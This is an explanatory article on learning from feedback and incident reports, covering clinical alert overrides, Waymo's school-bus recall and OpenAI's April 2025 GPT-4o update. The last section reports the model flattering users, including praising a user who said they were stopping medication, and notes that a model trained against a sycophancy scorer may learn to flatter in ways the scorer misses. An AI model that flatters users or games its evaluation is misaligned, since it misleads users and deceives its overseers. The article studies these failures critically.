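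Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) want to use overrides as training data but argue in *Learning from Disagreement* that developers must first sort them by cause. A clinician may know something that isn't in the record, in which case the system needs more data. She may disagree based on the same facts, which is a reason to change the model. She may have no time that day, or her clinic's protocol may require something else, and neither means the advice was bad. Or she may lack the experience to carry out the recommendation and need training or support.

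Researchers at Altitude, a health-care company, illustrate the danger with an invented case. If 35 of 50 doctors reject a recommended heart drug because they have never prescribed it, a system that learns from their rejections will stop suggesting the drug, even though it was the right choice. The researchers haven't yet published tests of their method, which has to infer the cause of each override from patterns of behaviour because clinicians don't label overrides by cause. Asking a sample of clinicians for their reasons would be slower but probably more reliable.

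Hospitals often respond to ignored alerts by showing fewer of them, which can create a fault that no override will reveal. Epic's sepsis prediction model produced so many false alarms that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this to fatigue and workload as much as to the model. Many hospitals let staff mute such alerts for a while. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting, the model's AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off false alarms early on, so muting those alarms also silenced the later warnings that mattered.

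Clinicians can't override an alert they never see, so missing alerts leave no override comments. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that alerts that fail to fire are especially hard to detect, and that malfunctions often last a long time. To find missing alerts, a hospital has to start from the patients, for example by listing everyone who developed sepsis last month and checking which of them the software had warned about.

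## Waymo and stopped school buses: a recall whose fix is under review

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to override them. When they began driving past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, in 2025, most of the evidence came from cameras on the buses. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, found a cause within weeks and updated its whole driverless fleet, but some cars still passed stopped buses afterwards. A year later, US regulators are asking whether the repair was good enough.

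Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. Some children then cross the road in front of the bus, where drivers may not see them in time.

Waymo develops the driving software, runs the taxi service and owns the cars, so it has everyone it needs for a repair within one company. A report about the invented route planner, by contrast, could get lost between the courier firm and the software company.

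### How US vehicle recalls work

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. If its Office of Defects Investigation suspects a defect, the office can open a *preliminary evaluation* to find out how widespread the problem is. The manufacturer must answer the office's questions. When NHTSA wrote to Waymo about school buses, it warned of penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

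In a *recall*, a manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and commits to fixing it. When the defect is in driving software, the fix is usually a software update, and the cars may spend little time off the road. Waymo doesn't need to write to the owners, because it owns all the cars.

A recall can be enough to end an investigation. Asianet Newsable's *US Regulator Closes Probe Into Waymo Vehicles* (2025) reports that in July 2025 NHTSA closed an earlier evaluation of unexpected driving by Waymo's cars, such as entering construction zones, citing the company's recalls. If NHTSA later doubts that a remedy was adequate, it can open a *recall query*. The agency may then demand a new or wider recall, but opening a query doesn't mean that the remedy failed.

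Manufacturers must also file eight quarterly progress reports on a recall, followed by three annual ones. NHTSA reminded Waymo of this in a letter about a later recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. A company that updates its own cars can reach 100% within days without showing that the remedy works. Developers of other AI systems have separate and much newer reporting duties.

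### What went wrong in the software

Most public information about the fault comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo described its school bus recall. The fault appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo rolled out widely in mid-September.

Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. For example, the software might predict too early that the bus was about to pull out, and so treat the car waiting in front of it as an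 obstacle.

Both features were reasonable, since cars should let buses through and predicting other drivers' movements is a large part of driving. The fault came from combining them, and this kind of fault is hard to foresee by testing each feature separately. The more than 100 million miles Waymo's cars had driven by July 2025 could not have exposed the new behaviour, because they came before the August release.

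On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo detected the event through its field monitoring, and police issued no citation. The company later recognised it as the first known case of the fault.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. It is unclear from the public filings whether this was the same event. A media report about this incident led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the evaluation, lists only that incident, but the investigators thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

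The office's triage was sensible because it considered how many chances the same software had to repeat the mistake. Counting reports and waiting for a tenth would have lost time.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why more of its cars were passing stopped school buses, found the fault and wrote a correction. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction as a *hotfix*, an update outside the normal schedule. The committee also began analysing how dangerous the behaviour was. After testing the update, Waymo sent it to its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

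On 2 December, another internal body, the Safety Board, reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update, so the recall put the completed repair on the public record without changing the cars.

The last car was updated 56 days after the first known event. The engineers didn't have to persuade customers to install anything, and they could trace the behaviour to a particular release.

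The new software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's description of the remedy doesn't mention correcting the faulty predictions. If they remain, the new rule should make them harmless in front of a school bus, which is a more reliable repair than trying to get every prediction right. But the rule works only if the software recognises the flashing lights or stop arm.

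### The cameras on the buses

Austin's school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) reported that the district passed cases on to the local police, who issued citations to Waymo. This is close to ideal for the capture step, because nobody had to notice the car, remember the details or decide whether complaining was worth the trouble.

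According to the district, Waymo wrote to it on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The rollout began that day and finished on 17 November.

Lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (ISD) replied on 20 November. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), they counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo's letter. In one case, the car drove past the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

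It was too early for the lawyers to write that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The 19 clips date from 19 August to 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025), so all of them came before the end of the rollout. The cars in the last five clips may still have been running the old software. Waymo could have avoided some of this confusion by telling the district when it expected to update the last car.

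Later cases of Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses are better evidence. A district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo* (2025) said the company received its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

Waymo refused to stop driving at school hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its software fixes were sufficient and had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The district had no authority over where Waymo drove, but it could take its evidence to people with more power. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped as requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Eight days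 later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. Given the timing, the email may have influenced the decision, although the board was also reviewing analysis begun in October.

In early December, the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, said the cars committed "another two or three violations" on the road after that. A car park is better suited to checking whether the software recognises different makes of bus than to reproducing a busy street where other drivers are passing the bus too.

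The district's reports reached people who could act on them, and Waymo replied. But the district wanted the cars off the road until someone had shown that the repair worked, and Waymo wanted to keep driving in the meantime unless someone showed that the repair had failed.

### Why the counts differ

People following the case have met at least five different totals.

| Total | Who counted | What the total covers |
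|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations it attributes to the diagnosed fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 | Austin school district | Illegal passes by Waymo cars, 19 August to 14 November 2025 |
| 24 | Austin school district | Illegal passes from the start of the school year to mid-January 2026 |
| 6 | Atlanta's public schools | Cases known to the district by early December 2025 |
| 8 | NHTSA | Citations from the Austin district that it lists in its November 2026 recall query |

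Waymo's count of 12 is narrower than Austin's 19 because it includes only passes that led to a citation and that Waymo traced to the fault in the August release. Austin's cameras had been recording since the first day of school, about a month before most Waymo cars received that release, so some of the earlier passes may have had another cause.

Hafezizadeh also said that some Waymo cars did not stop at all before reaching the bus. That doesn't match the diagnosed fault, which affected cars that had stopped or were stopping. Waymo's total of 12 leaves out at least seven of Austin's 19 cases, and possibly more, because police in Atlanta also cited Waymo and the total may include some of their citations.

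Federal investigators used the broadest definition. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, they asked Waymo about every allegation that one of its cars had passed a school bus that had its stop arm out or was preparing to load children, loading them or finishing. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Bot Mutiny compared the agency's filing with press reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but could not explain why the filing lists only eight Austin citations.

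All these totals also depend on how incidents are detected. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras, while those from Atlanta depend on somebody witnessing a violation. Los Angeles's school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents, but we can't tell whether the cars behaved better there without knowing how many of its buses carry cameras.

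### The remote worker who answered "No"

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. Another car passed the bus. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

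This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but, like NASA with its reports from pilots, cannot order them. Its investigation is still open and also covers other times Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years.

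The November update could hardly have prevented the 12 January event. It was meant to keep the car stopped for a school bus with active signals, but the agent answered that there were none, so the car would have driven on even if the update worked as Waymo intended. Until the agent replied, the car had behaved better than most of the human drivers around it.

Different software might have helped, though. Waymo could have programmed the car to reject a "No" if its own sensors detected flashing red lights or a stop arm. It could also have made the car wait until the bus drove away, or required two agents to agree before a car passed any school bus. Each of these changes would sometimes make a car wait needlessly beside a parked bus and hold up traffic, which the features for making way were supposed to prevent. Delaying other drivers for a few minutes seems reasonable when passing the bus could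 kill a child.

How much a second agent would help depends on why the first one was wrong. If, hypothetically, each agent answered this question wrongly once in 200 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 40,000 times. But both would be looking at the same pictures, so if the stop arm was too small or blurred on the screen, the second agent would probably make the same mistake. An agent who saw several cars driving past might also have assumed that the bus wasn't loading. The NTSB has not yet published what the agent could see or why the agent answered "No".

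Depending on the cause, the remedy might be a sharper image, a clearer question, more training or more staff. An engineer would need the remote assistance log to choose among them, or even to tell this pass from the ones in October, because the bus camera's video shows a Waymo car stopping and then driving past the bus in both cases. NHTSA had asked for such material in its December request, including all video of remote assistance during any incident. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the screen that its agents use.

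### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

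The fact that the majority of passes came after the update could be consistent with a large improvement. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. The real counts are confidential, but as an invented example, suppose that cars passed 18 stopped school buses in those nine weeks and 25 in the following 50. Most of the passes would have come after the update, even though the rate fell from 2.0 to 0.5 a week.

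Passes seem to have become less frequent in Austin. The school district counted 19 in the roughly twelve weeks up to 14 November, and five more in the nearly nine weeks to mid-January. The later period included school holidays, so the rate on school days fell less than the totals suggest. At least one of the later passes was due to a remote agent's mistake rather than the fault that Waymo had repaired.

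To check the fix properly, someone would have to divide the number of passes by the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus, before and after the update, and separate the passes by cause. In December, NHTSA requested the data to do this, including how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version it was running in each incident, and when it had called for remote assistance.

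Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements around school buses and "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny, which couldn't verify this. If true, it is good evidence that the cars now behave better. At the autumn's rate of 1.5 passes a week, even three school weeks without one would happen by chance only about 1% of the time (*e*⁻⁴·⁵ ≈ 0.011). Cameras on buses also keep recording passes, whereas people may stop reporting a problem once they no longer expect a repair.

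But the absence of citations doesn't prove that there were no passes, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and a police force willing to issue it. The months since March also included the summer holidays. NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if later changes to the software or to remote assistance stopped the passes but the November 2025 update was inadequate. The query is about whether that update was adequate.

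Waymo also stated in the recall report that the fault had caused no collisions. This proves little about safety, because most drivers who illegally pass a school bus don't hit anyone either. Even 24 passes without a collision would rule out only a collision risk above about 12% per pass, with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12). A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, and NHTSA is investigating that separately.

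### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

When CBS News asked about the school buses, Waymo cited its overall safety record, including a claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That record matters for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but a school district can't use it to judge how they behave around its buses, because a car that is excellent at avoiding pedestrians can still have a fault that appears only beside a bus's stop arm.

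Waymo's claim that the updated cars drive better than humans in these situations is more relevant, but Axios reported no figures to support it. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps ten times worse.

The Austin school district's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. In a school year of about 36 weeks that is nearly 200 a week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week made up about 0.8% of them. To have done better than the average driver that autumn, Waymo's cars must have made up more than 0.8% of the traffic that met a stopped school bus. Waymo knows how many such encounters its cars have, and could settle the disagreement by publishing the number.

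Koopman also argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests something like a points system for driverless fleets. The comparison is a little unfair, since a fleet drives far more than any one person. A reader replied that most people commit minor traffic violations every day, and asked whether a rare weakness would be worth accepting if the cars prevent many deaths and injuries overall. That would be a hard choice if the weakness couldn't be repaired, but if engineers can correct a fault in weeks, the practical question is what the cars should do until then.

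### Limits on use while engineers look for a fix

A company that doesn't have a repair yet can reduce the danger by limiting where or when its system operates. It doesn't need to understand the cause, as long as it knows the conditions under which the fault appears. Waymo set such limits several times in 2026.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted its service at times and places where faster roads were likely to flood, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. In May, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covered 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were still an interim remedy then, and engineers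 were working on the final one.

Freeway construction zones were harder. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. These cars had entered from the next lane, so better information about closed ramps might not have kept them out. This time the committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

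The Safety Board first asked for more information, then decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone, but this safeguard depends on the agents giving the right answer.

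The cars drove into closed lanes again at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but a few days later three more cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. The public accounts don't establish whether these events had the same causes as those in the spring, but they do show that three months back on freeways was not enough of a test.

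California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and one that had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

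On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for the closed lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes when it filed and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

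Waymo was willing to stop driving on freeways and flood-prone roads, but not to stop driving in Austin during school hours. Avoiding certain roads disrupts service less because a taxi can often take another route, whereas the district wanted the cars off the streets for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo could also argue that its passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers, who pass the district's stopped buses thousands of times a year.

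However, Waymo could have restricted its service without stopping it entirely. Koopman mentions putting safety drivers in the cars, or avoiding school buses by using the online apps that track them. Waymo might also have kept its cars away from bus routes at school times, much as it later changed its maps to avoid floods. The case was strongest for a limit of less than three weeks, from 30 October to 17 November, when the company knew about the fault and some cars were still running the old software.

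After that, the case depended on whether the update had worked, which the district and Waymo disagreed about. California's motor vehicle department could settle a similar disagreement by ordering the cars off the freeways, but the school district could only make requests. Koopman saw no sign that state regulators had imposed any consequences on Waymo for passing the district's stopped buses.

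## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: user ratings that rewarded flattery

Like the Austin school district, expert testers inside OpenAI could object but couldn't make the company act on their objections. In April 2025, some of them felt that an update to ChatGPT was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days, users were complaining that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly.

The fault is known as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to praise users and agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI had already warned against it in the Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave. Users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers had probably helped cause the sycophancy.

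### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day, someone on X complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025).

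More examples followed over the weekend. One user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful", as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (2025). Another said they planned to stop taking medication, and ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Some of these users were only teasing the chatbot, but someone who meant to stop their medication might have taken the praise seriously.

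On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two published accounts.

OpenAI responded much faster than Waymo had with the school buses, partly because it already had an older version to go back to. The complaints were also unusually easy to act on, because users posted screenshots showing both the question and the answer, and Altman, who could order a fix, read some of them himself.

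### How a rating becomes a reward

To build a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large amount of text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then uses *reinforcement learning*. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's engineers decide how much weight each signal gets.

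ChatGPT users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Nobody has rated the new answers a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model on past ratings to predict what users would click. That prediction can then serve as a reward signal.

In this invented example, a user asks for an opinion on her plan to open a café, and her own figures show that the rent will exceed the takings. An honest answer points this out. It scores 0.9 for quality but only 0.4 for its predicted rating. A flattering answer praises her courage and misses the problem, so it scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for its rating. The total reward is

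*reward = quality weight × quality + ratings weight × rating*

| Quality weight | Ratings weight | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.95 | Honest |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.40 | Flattering |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.13 | Honest |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.85 | Honest |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.03 | Flattering |

Doubling the ratings weight from 0.5 to 1.0 makes the flattering answer win, though neither answer has changed. With these scores, it wins whenever the ratings weight is more than four-fifths of the quality weight. The last three rows show two smaller changes, raising the ratings weight to 0.7 and cutting the quality weight to 0.8. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead, so an engineer who tested each change separately would miss the problem.

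OpenAI's diagnosis was similar. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that retrained the model without the ratings signal. The ratings are a likely cause, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from them.

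### Why people reward agreement

Users who can't judge whether an answer is accurate can still tell at once whether it is pleasant. This problem is worse because they rate answers before seeing the consequences. The café owner clicks thumbs-up today, and nobody asks her to rate the answer again when she loses her savings next year. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

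The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that people could prefer the flattering model in a trial and hate it after release because flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but become irritating when every answer is like that. She compared it to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests and then met a public backlash. Alternatively, the people who complained may not have been the ones who liked the model in the trial. A longer trial with the same users could separate the two explanations, because their ratings should fall over time if Piper is right.

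### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the update. The first was its *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the launch process. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, though its tests later missed other faults that users noticed.

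The second was an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe this trial in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Several candidates went into the trial, and a version called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

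The results of OpenAI's trials were almost no help in judging whether the update was sycophantic, though they looked like independent support for it. The trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage. If training on clicks had produced a model that pleased people at the expense of accuracy, that change would have appeared as an improvement in a trial that counted clicks.

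The third was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

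Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but nobody recorded it as a formal finding. That would be a loss at triage similar to the one at the Boston hospitals. The difference matters because vague unease about tone is much easier to overrule than a named fault that the company's own guidelines prohibit.

### Why the warning did not stop the release

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results solely because of "the subjective flags of the expert testers." It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor the New York Times investigation names who made the final decision.

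The testers could advise against a launch but not block one. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered attempts to misuse the model, which wouldn't include an ordinary user receiving bad advice in a warm tone. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track overall progress.

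The decision to release the update is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. Testers who examine every update may feel that many of them are slightly off, and a company that acted on every such feeling would rarely release anything. OpenAI hasn't published the testers' record on earlier updates, including how often they objected to one that turned out fine, so outsiders can't know how much weight their warning deserved.

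The company would have done better to delay the release for a few days and test the feeling than to choose between it and a number. Someone could have written a hundred prompts in which the user is plainly wrong, run them on the old and new versions, and counted how often each version agreed with the user. The complaints that appeared within hours of the release suggest the difference wouldn't have been hard to find.

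### The version that OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users that the rollback had restored a model with more balanced behaviour. That model, called GG inside the company, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Altman had written on the Sunday that "the last couple of" updates were the problem, so rolling back one update couldn't have removed all of the sycophancy. According to the investigation, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding.

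The rollback removed the version users were complaining about, but only part of the fault. OpenAI also kept an adjusted system prompt on the older model, though it later acknowledged that adjusting the prompt has a more limited effect than further training. Public complaints died down, but that is poor evidence that the fault was fixed, because people who enjoy or believe flattery have no reason to report it.

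In March 2025, the month before the update, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded some to senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. But the company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and didn't yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

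The New York Times identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. These cases don't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and most can't be blamed on HH, which was in use for only a few days. But they suggest that the most serious reports were the March emails, which praised the product, not the April complaints that led to the rollback.

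### Training on feedback and reading it

OpenAI still has good reason to use ratings. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, in many languages and for purposes that no group of testers could cover. If one in a thousand rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would get 500,000 ratings. Reading each of those conversations for eight seconds, about as long as the alert team at Mass General Brigham has for a comment, would take roughly 1,100 hours a week, the work of 28 full-time staff, and eight seconds is far too short to judge a long conversation. Ratings let OpenAI learn from all of these conversations without reading each one, and the company is surely right that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

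But training on ratings changes the model without anyone having to find out what went wrong. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, slow, rude or unwelcome, and training averages it with many other ratings. If nine users enjoy a false compliment and a tenth objects, their ratings outweigh the objection. A person who reads the objection can recognise that it is correct, as the hospital team did when one comment led them to a missing beta blocker.

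Biased ratings also do much less damage when people use them only to decide which conversations to read. Reviewers then waste time on some good answers and miss some bad ones. When developers train the model on the ratings, the bias affects its answers to everyone, including people who never rate anything.

A warning isn't enough if the person who reads it can't halt the release, or can but has a rule of trusting the metrics. In April, the testers' comments reached people who could have delayed the update, but no process required them to resolve the disagreement between the comments and the metrics before releasing it.

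Developers can also turn user feedback into a test, which avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the report on testing published with that model, describes a set of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. OpenAI runs new models on these conversations and uses another model with web access to look for errors, so the score doesn't depend on whether users like the answers.

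A set of questions that older models got wrong makes newer models look slightly better than they are, but the improvement still seems real. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, the larger of two new models made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the flagged conversations, and did about as well on two sets of prompts chosen in other ways.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

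On 2 May 2025, OpenAI announced these changes to how it approves updates:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Spot checks by staff would count for more in the final decision.
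- In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept its promise to test its next major model for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

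OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, which adds a penalty for flattery to offset the user ratings. The same month, OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. However, a model trained to lower its sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects and still flatter in subtler ways. OpenAI doesn't say in the GPT-5 system card whether the scorer used in training also produced the published results.

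The new test didn't cover related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and ran them on the version of GPT-5 that had been in use since August. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 27% of the August version's answers in the mental health test complied with company policy, compared with 93% for the October update. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary conversations would have gone much better. Still, OpenAI had released a less sycophantic model without knowing about this weakness.

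A/B tests also improved. By November 2025, OpenAI was using them to count undesirable answers in sensitive conversations, which is much more useful than counting how many people liked the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October model, both on fixed prompts and, with low confidence, in the A/B test. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating. Neither that card nor the one for August 2026 includes a sycophancy score, so outsiders can't follow the trend, though OpenAI may still run a sycophancy test internally.

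It is harder to tell whether behaviour problems can now block a launch. OpenAI publishes system cards for models it has released, so they don't show which ones it held back. The August 2026 update is the closest public parallel to the April decision. In simulated conversations about self-harm that were designed to be difficult, 9.9% of the larger model's answers broke policy, up from 3.3% for the June version. A trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI launched the update and promised to investigate the discrepancy between the two results.

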